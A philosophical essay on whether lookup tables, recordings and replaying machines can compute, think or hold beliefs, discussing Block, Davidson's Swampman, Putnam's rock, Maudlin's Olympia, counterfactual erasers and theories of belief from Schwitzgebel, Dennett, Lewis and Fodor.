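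A version of Block's conversational machine that came about by accident would echo nobody. Block thinks it would be just as unintelligent as the version people wrote, because its information processing would be just as elementary. The version people wrote seems intelligent because its programmers were clever, and the other seems so by accident. This clarifies what the pun and the radio can show. Learning that Jones wrote the pun removes a reason for thinking that the machine is intelligent, but his authorship isn't what makes the machine unintelligent.

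Yudkowsky also says that, in his opinion, a table produced by genuine chance wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Such a table has no source to trace, so his view of it depends, like Block's, on what it lacks inside.

McDermott allows accidental tables into the test, since no actors made them. He notes that almost all random tables would print gibberish, while a few would do amazing things, such as settling any mathematical conjecture typed into them. He thinks that most of these tables would have no psychological states, but he asks how we could dismiss the possibility that one that could pass for a person was an extremely optimised version of a model of a mind. An accidental table couldn't literally be an optimised model, because nobody started with a model and optimised it. It could only be identical to what the optimising would have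 produced, and a table written by actors could be identical to that too. If being identical is enough for having a mind, then the actors' table also has one, and McDermott's rule against it concerns only fair play in the test.

### Swampman

An accidental table lacks both a person's past and a person's inner workings. To see whether the missing past matters by itself, we need a case with the inner workings but no past, and Donald Davidson described one in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless says that the replica can't recognise his friends, because it never knew anything before. He also doesn't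 see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) quotes his description, and Millikan's own theory also makes what a belief is about depend on history.

Block and Davidson would therefore deny thoughts to an accidental table for different reasons. Block would do so because the table's processing is simple, unlike the Swampman's, and Davidson because the table lacks a suitable past, as the Swampman does.

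Davidson's reason also seems to apply to tables that people wrote. The writers have met people and learned words, but the machine hasn't. A newly built model of the aunt would lack that past too. McDermott says it would need delusional memories of things like eating strawberries and cream. If nothing can think without the right kind of past, this model never had any thoughts for the table to inherit, and McDermott's argument fails before he unrolls the loop.

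Still, it is hard to believe that the Swampman has no thoughts at all. If five adults and seven children were coming to dinner, he would lay twelve places and notice if he had laid thirteen. Block's cell-for-cell duplicate doesn't remember a bar mitzvah because he never had one. This suggests the more modest conclusion that remembering an event or recognising a friend requires an earlier encounter, but believing that 5+7 is 12 may not.

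The Swampman also soon acquires a past. If one of Davidson's friends visits on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, the Swampman has met him by the second visit, and what the Swampman heard during the first can affect what he thinks and says during the second. The accidental table's entries, by contrast, would not change even if someone restarted it every hour for a year.

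## Whether parts that are never used can matter

To work out 3+4 on the adder with two wheels, someone turns the units wheel three steps and then four more, and it stops at 7. The pin that pushes the tens wheel does nothing, because the units wheel never passes from 9 to 0. If the pin had been missing, the units wheel would still have turned seven steps and stopped at 7. Without the pin, though, the adder gets 45 of the 100 sums of two single digits wrong.

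If a machine's beliefs depend on how it would have answered other questions, they seem to depend on parts like the pin. Many of the parts that would have handled other inputs are idle during any one run, and it is hard to see how removing an idle part could change what the machine is thinking at the time. But if it can't, someone could remove every part a computing machine doesn't use for 3+4, leaving it no better than a fixed recording of "7", without changing its mental state. It would follow that either the recording believes something about the sum or the computing machine never did.

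Philosophers have developed this challenge mainly as an argument about consciousness. They use it against the idea that running a program depends partly on how a system would respond to inputs it never receives. Others adopted that idea to avoid the conclusion that a rock could count as running almost any program.

### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, runs every *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for which state follows which. Block's Coke machine, for example, has two states. Putnam began with automata that take no input. Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

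Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, so that in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Now watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its states in the seven successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇, and define two broader states:

*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

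The rock has gone through the sequence *abababa*. If running a program only means passing through states that someone can match to the program's states, then the rock has run this program. Someone could match the rock's states in the same way to the steps a computer takes to add 3 and 4. If having a mind consists in running the right automaton, then the rock has a mind.

Chalmers objects that the rock matched the automaton only once, by chance. He doesn't object that *a* and *b* are artificial, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out. To *implement* an automaton, a system in state *a* must go reliably into state *b*, whereas a passing lorry could have shaken the rock into some other state. The automaton may also have rules for states that didn't come up, such as a rule that C leads to D. The system must then be one that would have gone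 into a state matching D if it had been in a state matching C. The rock reproduces only a *trace*, the series of states that the automaton goes through on one occasion.

These conditions are easy to meet for automata without inputs. Chalmers shows that any system with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings implements every such automaton. The clock provides a series of states, and each new setting of the dial provides another series to match to the states that haven't come up. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states follow one another in a single sequence, while a person would have acted differently in different circumstances. Chalmers says a clockwork figure or a film of someone's life might match that person state for state without thinking.

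A simple machine can implement a complex automaton even when the automaton takes inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If someone adds a dial and a device that records inputs to the first machine, it implements the prime-tester's automaton, because every history of inputs leaves the recording device in a different state, and one can match these states to the prime-tester's. For a similar reason, Chalmers says, a giant lookup table may implement any automaton that gives the same replies.

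His solution is to require that states have parts. In what he calls a *combinatorial state automaton*, each part of a state corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and what each part does next depends in specified ways on the other parts and the input. This resembles the internal dependence that the adder has and the exhaustive table lacks. It also increases the number of counterfactuals the system must satisfy, since its parts must respond correctly even in combinations that never occur.

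### Klara and Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) used these counterfactuals to argue against computational theories of consciousness. He asked how little a machine could do on a particular run and still count as running its program.

Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly produces some experience, such as a toothache. Klara is a *Turing machine*, a machine that moves step by step along a tape. At each step it reads an entry, may change it, and goes into a new inner state. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each full for 1 or empty for 0. Anyone who knows which troughs are full at the start can work out which trough Klara will visit at each step and what it will do there. Maudlin therefore rearranges the troughs in the order of Klara's visits. Where Klara would return to a trough, he puts a second one in the later position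 and joins the two with a pipe.

A much simpler machine can now make the same changes. An arm with a hose moves along the row from left to right, filling the troughs that Klara would have filled and draining those that Klara would have emptied, while barriers keep the water out of the rest. But the arm would move in the same way whatever the troughs contained, so the machine only replays a fixed sequence, as a recording does. Maudlin assumes that nobody who explains consciousness by computation would want to call such a machine conscious.

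Maudlin then restores the missing counterfactuals. He puts a float at each trough and chains it to a copy of Klara that a block of wood has jammed at the corresponding step. If the trough isn't as full as it should be when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara carries on the computation. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, would respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it runs Klara's program. With the original contents, however, the arm does all the work, and every copy of Klara stands still.

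One can build a small version of Olympia that adds two single digits. If someone types 3+4, a recording prints 7. If they type any other sum, a switch starts a computing machine, which adds the digits. The whole device gives the correct answer to all 100 sums, but the computing machine does nothing when the sum is 3+4.

Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency:** any machine that runs the right program on the right input has the experience.
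- **Necessity:** a system has the experience only if it is carrying out a nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience:** two systems that go through the same physical activity during a period have the same experience, if any, during that period.

Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache, while necessity implies that the arm without the copies of Klara does not. But the same things happen in both cases, so supervenience implies that they must have the same experience. Maudlin thinks a computational theory needs both sufficiency and necessity, and he finds supervenience too plausible to give up. He concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

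Maudlin also considers two smaller changes, in case removing so much machinery seems bound to alter the physical activity. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy of Klara without touching them, but would jam them if the block came out. In the other, the chains gradually rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. Either change would remove the counterfactuals and, on the computational theory, Olympia's toothache, although nothing that happens during the run would be different.

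He also describes a pinball machine that has lost a few pins the ball never goes near. The ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although the missing pins could have changed its path after a different launch. Then he imagines recording a brain twice and finding exactly the same neurons firing at the same rates, even though a connection that was unused both times broke in between. It would be strange to think that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

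Maudlin's argument doesn't rely on the feeling that water and troughs are the wrong material for a mind. He says he can't understand how pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons do.

### Multiplying by zero

Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations* (1993), replies that the same reasoning would rule out a computational theory of multiplication. Suppose a machine made of tanks and hoses can multiply any two numbers, with the water level in a tank standing for a number, but people only ever ask it to multiply by zero. It then only knocks out stoppers and empties tanks. The parts that would have multiplied 3 by 4 are idle, but without them nobody could say that the machine was running a multiplication program rather than one that always answers 0. Hardcastle thinks it would be absurd to conclude that multiplying isn't a computation.

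She argues that Maudlin confuses performing a particular calculation with running a program. A particular calculation depends only on what happens at the time, whereas running a program also depends on what would have happened with other inputs. Similarly, she says, being in a particular conscious state depends only on present activity, but being a conscious system requires the possibility of other states. She therefore accepts that Maudlin's arm has the experience even without the copies of Klara. If the wind blew the leaves in her backyard into a pattern that briefly matched her brain on waking, she would say the leaves had an experience too, although they would not be a conscious system.

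This makes particular states too easy to have. Hardcastle says that multiplying two particular numbers is just producing the right output for that input. By that standard, the fixed recording, which always prints 7, adds when someone types 3+4 or 0+7 but not when she types 9+9, although it does exactly the same thing each time. The sleeper who mumbles "seven" at the right moment would also have done a sum. Hardcastle's distinction between a calculation and a program is useful, but producing the right output is not enough for a calculation.

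Her parallel does help to locate the trouble. People accept that whether a machine is multiplying can depend partly on idle parts, and they seem to object only when something like a toothache is supposed to depend on them. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) gives an even simpler case than multiplying, in which one program applies "and" to two stored values and another applies "or". If both values are true, both programs give "true" and end in the same state, yet they are different programs.

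### Deleting the paths not taken

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, tries to show that the unused parts of a program can't matter by removing them one at a time. He imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it experiences. While the robot looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour, an engineer deletes each path in the program that the robot doesn't take, until only a single sequence of states is left. Bishop argues that the robot's experience of red can't have faded along the way, because each deletion removed only states that the robot never entered. But Putnam's method can match a single sequence of states to any open system. So if the program gives the robot experiences, rocks have them too. Bishop concludes that running a program doesn't produce experiences.

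He adapts this from one of Chalmers's own arguments, in which chips that do the same job replace someone's neurons one by one, and it seems incredible that her experience could fade as a result. Even the original argument is controversial, and Mogensen disputes it in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

The computing machine shows what Bishop's deletions involve. To add 3 (0011) and 4 (0100), it uses only three of the eight lines in its column rule, since no column has two 1s and nothing needs carrying. An engineer could reduce it to a recording in three steps:

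| Version | What it does with 3+4 | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| All eight lines | Prints 7 | 100 of 100 |
| Only the three lines that 3+4 uses | Prints 7 | 51 of 100 |
| In each column, only the line that 3+4 uses there | Prints 7, but stops at any other sum | 1 of 100 |
| In each column, a fixed digit with no check on the input | Prints 7, as it does for any sum | 8 of 100 |

Up to the third version, the engineer removes only lines that the machine doesn't use for 3+4. The third version still checks the digits before it writes anything, like a lock that only one key opens. To turn it into a recording, she also has to remove the checking, which the machine did use in the original run. So removing idle parts alone can't turn the computing machine into a recording. However, a defender of Bishop could stop at the third version, which is already a poor candidate for having any thoughts about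 addition.

Bishop reports Chalmers's reply that the robot loses its sensitivity to input and ends up as a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that losing sensitivity can't matter in itself. Suppose the link between the robot's camera and its image store breaks, leaving the store stuck on a picture of a red square. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it, but its program runs as before on the same data, so its experience should be the same, like a hallucination of red. That seems right, but unlike the deletions, the broken link leaves the program sensitive to what is in the store. If the store had held a picture of a blue square, the program would have reported blue. Chalmers makes a similar point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. Signals from outside no longer reach their brains, but their brains would still respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the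 visual cortex.

### Counting only the parts at work

Colin Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008), argues that we can disregard idle machinery without giving up computation. On his view, whether something is computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the work, and a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. An adder without its pin would therefore still be adding when it got from 3 and 4 to 7, because its units wheel moves on one place for each step, as it would have done for other small numbers. It seems that a piece of metal between Klara's gears wouldn't make any difference either.

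One can apply this idea to sums by asking what each machine could still do if someone removed everything that it didn't use for 3+4:

| Machine | Part used for 3+4 | Sums right with only that part |
|---|---|---|
| Adder with wheels | Units wheel | 55 of 100 |
| Binary computing machine | Three lines of the column rule | 51 of 100 |
| Exhaustive table | One entry | 1 of 100 |
| Recording with a standby | The recording | 8 of 100 |

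The recording's eight sums are the ones that happen to come to 7, so its score doesn't show that its answers depend on the digits. The computing machine's score would be different for some other sums, because they use different lines of its rule. All four machines answer every sum correctly when complete, but in the adder and the computing machine, the parts that answer one question can also answer many others.

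It isn't always clear what counts as a part, though. The units wheel has ten teeth, and adding 3 and 4 may use only seven of them. If someone filed off the other three, the wheel would still turn to 7, but it could no longer reach 8. The puzzle about the pin would arise again with the wheel's teeth.

A part can also do something by staying still, because its stillness can carry information. Suppose a driver sees that her fuel warning light is off and drives past the petrol station. If the bulb had burned out, she would have driven past in the same way, but the unlit bulb would have given her no information about her fuel. Maudlin makes the same point about Olympia's chains. A sound chain that hangs slack carries information about its trough, because it would have moved if the trough had been different, whereas a rusted one carries none. He takes this as a sign that experience shouldn't be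 explained in terms of information. But whether the driver knows she has enough fuel does seem to depend on whether the bulb works.

Klein returned to Maudlin's argument in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018). He points out that the argument doesn't need Putnam's claim about rocks, because Maudlin assumes that suitable counterfactual conditions stop every object from running every program. Klein also notes that Maudlin understands computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. This leaves open a version of computationalism that also requires separate interacting parts, as Chalmers's does. Olympia may not meet that requirement, because while its arm is moving, the arm's position alone stands in for all of Klara's inner machinery. Chalmers says only, in a note, that Maudlin's argument needs its own in-depth treatment.

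Standish reports another objection of Klein's, from 2015, that Olympia is a kind of *oracle machine*, a computer that can consult results from an outside source. Here the results come from an earlier computation. Somebody had to work out what Klara would do before putting the hose, rods and barriers in the right places, just as somebody had to do the sums before filling in an addition table. If computing is what matters, it happened before Olympia's arm moved.

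### A replay that does nothing

In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum put the problem in terms of recorded brain signals. They simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five neurons. Green light switches on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on at most one node, and only one neuron fires. They recorded the voltage in every neuron while the light was green, then replayed the recordings into the same neurons.

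A crude replay would overwrite each neuron's voltage, so the neurons would fire at the right times but no longer affect one another. Arnold Zuboff had imagined something similar in a story about a brain whose neurons are separated and each triggered by its own cartridge. Maudlin remarks that this destroys the program, because a neuron would then fire whether or not its neighbours did.

Gidon and colleagues also used a gentler method based on a *voltage clamp*, a laboratory device that continuously compares a neuron's voltage with the recorded value and injects current if the two differ. When they replayed the green recording under a red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they replayed it under a green light, the clamp injected no current, and the neurons made one another fire as they would have done without it. But while the clamp was on, the neurons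 couldn't have done anything else, whatever the colour of the light. The researchers therefore call it a "counterfactual eraser". If experience depends on computation, and computation depends on what else the neurons could have done, then switching on the clamp could dim or abolish an experience of green without changing anything the brain does.

The researchers use the five neurons only as a stand-in for whatever computation a reader thinks is conscious, so nobody needs to believe that five neurons see green. The simulation adds little to the thought experiment, because a clamp set to the voltages that a network will produce anyway has nothing to correct. A living brain would be different, since its activity is noisy and never repeats exactly. Gidon and colleagues say that the clamp would replace the new noise with the recorded noise, so it would constantly be doing something.

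Some theorists would accept the result. *Integrated information theory* ties consciousness to how a system's parts can affect one another, not to what they are doing at the moment. According to Gidon and colleagues, it implies that the clamp greatly reduces consciousness even when it injects nothing. The theory also allows a brain to be highly conscious while all its neurons are silent, as long as their connections are intact. People who find that hard to believe will probably also doubt that an inactive clamp could reduce consciousness.

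The clamp works like the idle blocking device on the computing machine, and Gidon and colleagues themselves compare it to Frankfurt's example. If someone disables the clamp, the neurons respond to red light in their usual way. Olympia differs because, if someone disables the copies of Klara, nothing remains that would respond to different contents in the troughs. This suggests asking whether the parts that actually produced an output would have produced other suitable outputs if nothing had interfered. The clamped neurons would have, but Olympia's arm and the recording with a standby would not.

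An advantage of the suggestion is that hanging metal between the gears or letting the chains rust makes no difference to whether Olympia computes. But it requires rejecting Maudlin's sufficiency claim, because it implies that Olympia, though ready for every input, computes nothing while only the arm is moving. Maudlin reaches a similar conclusion, allowing that a mind may have to run a certain kind of program, provided that the physical activity itself supports the counterfactuals.

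### Standing beliefs and present judgements

Maudlin chose consciousness for his argument because a conscious experience, such as a toothache, takes place at a particular time and is complete while it lasts. It is therefore plausible that only what is happening at that time can affect it. He grants that intelligence and understanding look more like dispositions, which can depend on inactive parts.

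What a person believes can certainly depend on parts of the brain that are not being used. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that 5+7 is 12, though nothing going on in her brain need have anything to do with sums. Suppose that during the night a small stroke destroys the tissue she would have used to remember where she parked her car. She wasn't thinking about the car, but she has lost her belief about where it is. The break in a connection that played no part in her brain activity can explain why she lost a belief, though it seems absurd as an explanation of why she stopped feeling a toothache. The supervenience claim is therefore false of standing beliefs, since two brains could go through the same activity all night while their owners believed different things.

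What the woman would say if someone woke her depends on the present state of her brain, including the parts at rest, just as whether a glass would break depends on its present structure. Paterson (2021) treats belief as related to brain states in the same way that fragility is related to molecular structure. Likewise, breaking off the adder's pin changes what the adder would do because it physically changes the adder.

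The metal between Klara's gears seems only to mask Olympia's abilities, as foam masks the fragility of a glass. The copies would jam as they started, but they are undamaged. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, uses Alexander Bird's term *antidote* for something that interferes in this way between a disposition's trigger and its usual effect. A rusted chain is more like the woman's stroke, because Olympia itself has lost a working connection.

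Unlike a standing belief, a judgment occurs at a particular moment, as a twinge of toothache does. The woman makes one when she hears "3+4?" and thinks "seven". Maudlin uses this to extend his argument. Capacities show themselves in particular acts, so if running a program makes a system intelligent, Olympia should solve a problem intelligently when the metal is out of the way and stupidly when it isn't. If its output is speech, it should mean what it says only in the first case, although it produces the same words in the same way in both.

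Idle parts may still be relevant to judgement. Suppose a chess player slides a rook to the back of the board and gives checkmate. Whether it is mate depends partly on pieces that nobody is touching and the moves they would allow. If one of the pawns hemming in the king had been missing, the king could have escaped, and the same move would only have been check. The content of a judgement may likewise depend on abilities that aren't being used. Someone who says "seven" to 3+4 but has no idea what to do with any other sum might just be repeating a sound she has learned. If she could also work out 3+5, that ability might help to make her thought a thought about addition, even when 3+5 isn't on her mind.

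Maudlin accepts that a newly created duplicate of his brain might have exactly the experiences he has when he ponders the fact that ice is made of water, yet be unable to think about that fact, because what a thought is about may depend on its causes. If so, his supervenience claim covers how a judgement feels but leaves open what it is about.

The recording with a standby contains a computing machine that could have added 3 and 4, so it may have whatever standing beliefs about sums a computing machine can have. But when it receives 3+4, its answer of 7 comes from the recording rather than the computing machine, so the answer doesn't express any of those beliefs.

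To answer 3+4, the exhaustive table uses only one of its 100 entries. The unused entries could still be standing beliefs, because nearly all of a person's beliefs are idle at any given moment too. But a person can combine her idle beliefs with what she is thinking about now, whereas each idle entry in the table can only supply the answer to its own sum.

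## What theories of belief say about replaying machines

Whether a table entry that only supplies one answer can be a belief depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most of them developed their theories to explain people, so we have to work out what those theories imply for a replaying machine.

Three machines show how the theories differ. The first is the fixed recording. The second is an exhaustive table that a team of people wrote for a robot that imitates Block's aunt. The third is a table for the same robot that a compiler worked out from a model of the aunt's mind. Suppose the two tables have identical entries and the aunt believes there is beer in her fridge. A theory on which belief depends only on what a system is like now must treat the tables alike, but a theory on which the system's history also matters may treat them differently.

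### Dispositions to act, feel and think

Strict behaviourism gives the simplest verdicts. The recording doesn't believe there is beer in the fridge, because it has none of the behavioural dispositions that go with that belief, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. The robot has all of them whichever table controls it, so it does believe there is beer. Most philosophers take the verdict on the robot as a reason to reject behaviourism. A behaviourist's best reply is probably to accept that verdict, as Pelczar does, and to add that a single neuron's activity looks as mindless as a search through a tape.

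Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, agrees that believing is nothing more than having certain dispositions, but he includes more of them. He calls the cluster that people associate with a belief its *dispositional stereotype*. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as offering some to a thirsty guest, to feel certain things, such as surprise at an empty fridge, and to think certain things, such as that there is beer in the house.

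No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. The more of the stereotype a person matches, and the more central those parts are, the more apt it is to say she has the belief. Which parts matter varies with context. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child studying for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone who wants to know how she will do in a quiz on dates can say she believes it, while someone interested in what she has learned about history might not.

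The robot has the behavioural part of the stereotype, but if a machine searching a tape has no conscious experience, it lacks the feelings. A person who fails to match a stereotype can sometimes have an excuse. A stingy man may not offer his guest a beer, but he will still think that he has some, and will behave normally once the guest has gone. The robot has no such excuse, because it would not feel surprise in any circumstances.

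Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers" are the opposite case. They have thoughts, feelings and desires about the weather but are built so that they can never act on them. Schwitzgebel counts them as believers because they have the other dispositions that go with belief, and their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour.

It is harder to say whether the robot has the dispositions to think. It will say yes when asked whether there is beer in the house, but it concludes this only if it has beliefs. Each belief will seem to lead to others in the right way if we assume the robot has all of the aunt's beliefs, but it draws no conclusions if we assume it has none. Schwitzgebel accepts that his account explains some beliefs by mentioning others. He sees no harm in this, because he wants to say when a human being has a particular belief, not to explain belief in other terms. But we can't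 use some of a machine's beliefs to establish others when all of them are in doubt.

The robot therefore falls somewhere between believing and not believing, and how close it comes to believing depends on how one judges its inferences. Schwitzgebel thinks people are often in between too. He describes a mother who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana, but grows suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. He says that once we know everything she is disposed to do, feel and think, there is no further question about what she really believes.

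Schwitzgebel has a good answer to the objection that this account counts the robot as a partial believer merely because it moves well. Talk of belief is useful because people who have some of the dispositions in the stereotype for a belief tend to have the rest. Where that pattern breaks down, as it does in the extreme case of the robot, he recommends describing the dispositions one by one instead of using the word "believes".

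Eric Schwitzgebel can't deny that a robot has beliefs just because it looks up its replies in a table, since in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he objects to theories that assume too much about how the mind works inside. Where the table came from also matters little to him, because he holds that what a person is disposed to do from now on is enough for belief.

### Whatever the intentional stance predicts

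According to *interpretivism*, the best interpretation of a thing's behaviour settles what it believes. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the *intentional stance*. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. He holds that if this method reliably predicts a large amount of a thing's behaviour, the thing is a believer in the fullest sense.

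Dennett's criterion for belief seems to let in almost anything, but he excludes cases where we already knew what a thing would do and chose the beliefs to fit. One could say, for example, that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and the lectern does stay put. The fixed recording fails in a similar way. Someone who supposes that it believes 3+4 is 7 and can add will expect an 8 when she types 3+5, and she will be wrong. If she supposes instead that it wants to print 7, 12 and 9, she will be right, but only because she has already read the tape.

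The stance makes the robot's behavior easier to predict. When a thirsty guest arrives, anyone who knows the aunt can predict that the robot will go to the fridge. Predicting this from the machine's design would require finding the right entry in a table too large for the universe to hold.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance is more than a short cut for people who can't do better, because it picks out real patterns in behaviour. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so predict how his finger will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. The robot's behaviour contains such patterns too. In different entries it opens the fridge, tells the guest where to look, or crosses beer off a shopping list. Someone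 who read the entries one at a time could miss that a person who believed there was beer would do all these things.

So by this test, the robot believes that there is beer. The small addition table does much worse because it could be used for other jobs, not because it stores its answers. Dennett says that a simple thermostat is hardly about temperature, since the same device could control the speed of a train or the water in a tank. Likewise, someone could use the addition table to sort parcels, with 5 and 7 as a postal code and 12 as the shelf. The robot's table would be very hard to use for another job, because its inputs and movements fit one kind of body in one kind of world.

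Dennett also says that his test puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a believer, but he presents this as a consequence of the test, not as an extra condition on being a believer. He imagines a thermostat that is given eyes, ears, some facts about geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Its inner structure has to become far more complicated, and its states come to follow from other states and serve as premises for further reasoning. Table entries don't do that, so the constraint might exclude the tables if it were a separate condition. Dennett argues separately that the brain, which is finite, compact and fast, must represent things in some economical and extendable way, because ten per cent more inputs can make a system many times more complicated. That gives a reason to think that nobody will ever meet the robot. If the robot did exist, it would be a believer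 by the test as stated in *True Believers*, although Dennett wanted a definition of intelligence to exclude machines whose search grows explosively.

One objection is that the stance works on the robot for the wrong reason. In Dennett's view, it works on people because evolution made them largely rational, whereas it works on the robot because somebody copied a rational person. He could reply that the stance does work, even if for the wrong reason, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks a belief must help produce the behaviour it explains. Dennett has also been less firm about what belief is. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that beliefs don't strictly exist, though we can hardly manage without talking about them. On that view, neither people nor the robot strictly have beliefs, and we can speak of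 the robot's beliefs in the same sense as we speak of people's.

### Beliefs as causes

Behaviourists and interpretivists look for belief in a thing's pattern of behaviour, while others look for it in whatever causes that pattern. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reports that Schwitzgebel makes this distinction, calling his own account "superficial" and its rivals "deep".

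David Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), treats everyday psychology as a theory, folk science rather than professional science. Its claims say what causes beliefs and desires and what they cause in turn. His method is to write the claims down, replace each mental word with a variable, and look for states that make the result true, or nearly true. A tiny part of the theory might read:

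- seeing beer in the fridge causes *x*;
- *x* and *y* together cause a walk to the fridge;
- *x*, with the news that a guest is coming, causes *z*;
- *z* prevents a trip to the shop.

Here *x* is the belief that there is beer, *y* is the desire for some, and *z* is the belief that the guest will have something to drink. If *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*) stands for these claims together, a system has the states only if

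there are an *x*, a *y* and a *z* such that *T*(*x*, *y*, *z*).

The same *x* has to fill its role in every line, which makes this version of functionalism much more demanding than a list of inputs and outputs.

The recording has no state caused by seeing or hearing anything. The robot does have such a state, the active entry in its table, but that entry changes with every input and stands for everything that has happened so far. The robot has no state that persists while it talks about the weather, then combines with a desire and so sends the robot to the fridge, and later combines with news of a guest to produce a further belief. On this reading, neither the robot nor either of the tables has beliefs.

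A defender of the table can point out that Lewis doesn't require a separate state for each belief. In *Reduction of Mind*, he denies that everyday psychology requires beliefs to be stored as sentences. So perhaps the active entry is the robot's entire system of beliefs and desires at that moment. It causes suitable movements, and new inputs replace it with a suitable next entry. If the table was computed from a model, each entry even corresponds to a state that the whole model would have been in.

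This is the best case for the tables that a causal theory allows, but it stops us from saying which belief caused an act. When the aunt walks to the fridge, we say she went because she believed there was beer in it, not because of what she believes about trains. If her only state were one vast condition that included both beliefs, we couldn't say this, because the whole condition would have caused the walk. Everyday psychology is full of such claims, and a theory that gives them up adds little to the behaviourist's dispositions.

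The tables also raise the problem of how closely a system must fit the theory. Too strict a standard might exclude Block's Martians, who share our behaviour but not our inner mechanisms, while too loose a standard would let the tables pass. A functionalist can reply that everyday psychology describes how beliefs combine with desires and with one another, without specifying the mechanisms. The Martians can therefore satisfy it in their own way, but the tables can't.

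Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's approach the best developed *internalist* one he knows. It starts from what is going on inside the believer, so it can't distinguish between two identical tables. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had posed his problem too individualistically, by asking what one man, Karl, believes given the physical facts about him, without asking about others of his kind. Considering others doesn't help show that a woman with a table for a brain has beliefs, even if she counts as one of our kind, because the states that play the role of belief in other people are states of ordinary brains, and she has none of those.

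### Sentences in the head

The case that lookup tables have beliefs is weakest under *representationalism*, a view that Jerry Fodor did most to develop. It holds that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a *mental representation*, an inner symbol with that meaning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version in which the symbols have parts, as sentences do. The thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers. Someone can also believe, doubt or hope for the same thing, because she can stand in different relations to the same symbol.

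These symbols take part in inference because of their form. If someone has stored "if P then Q" and comes to believe P, a rule adds Q, whatever P and Q mean. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to notice it. This made them readier to respond to an 8, so the inference seems to have happened automatically. Seeing an 8 didn't make them readier to respond to a 3.

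At first sight, a table entry might qualify as a representation. It is a string of symbols with parts, and the machine finds it by its form. It also looks like a conditional, "if the history so far is H, do R", and the machine gets from H to R much as a person gets from P to Q using "if P, then Q". A representationalist therefore has to decide whether the robot makes an inference every time it moves.

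R is probably not a belief, because nothing in the machine can use it as a premise. When the aunt concludes that her guest will have something to drink, she can go on to infer that she needn't go out. When the machine reaches R, the robot moves or speaks, and no second rule can build on the result. The robot's beliefs and hopes also share no symbol for beer. It says "I hope there's beer" from one entry and "There's beer" from another, and the machine does nothing with the word they share. An entry in either table therefore only triggers output. The model may have had a store of beliefs that it used in inferences, but the compiler removed it.

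Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people keep their beliefs in separate fragments that can contradict one another. Lewis, for example, said he used to believe that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. A defender of the robot might use their own idea to argue that its belief about the beer is also fragmented, spread across an enormous number of table entries. But each of Lewis's fragments was large enough to reason with. He could have used his belief about the street to plan many different walks, whereas each entry in the table contains only one response to one history.

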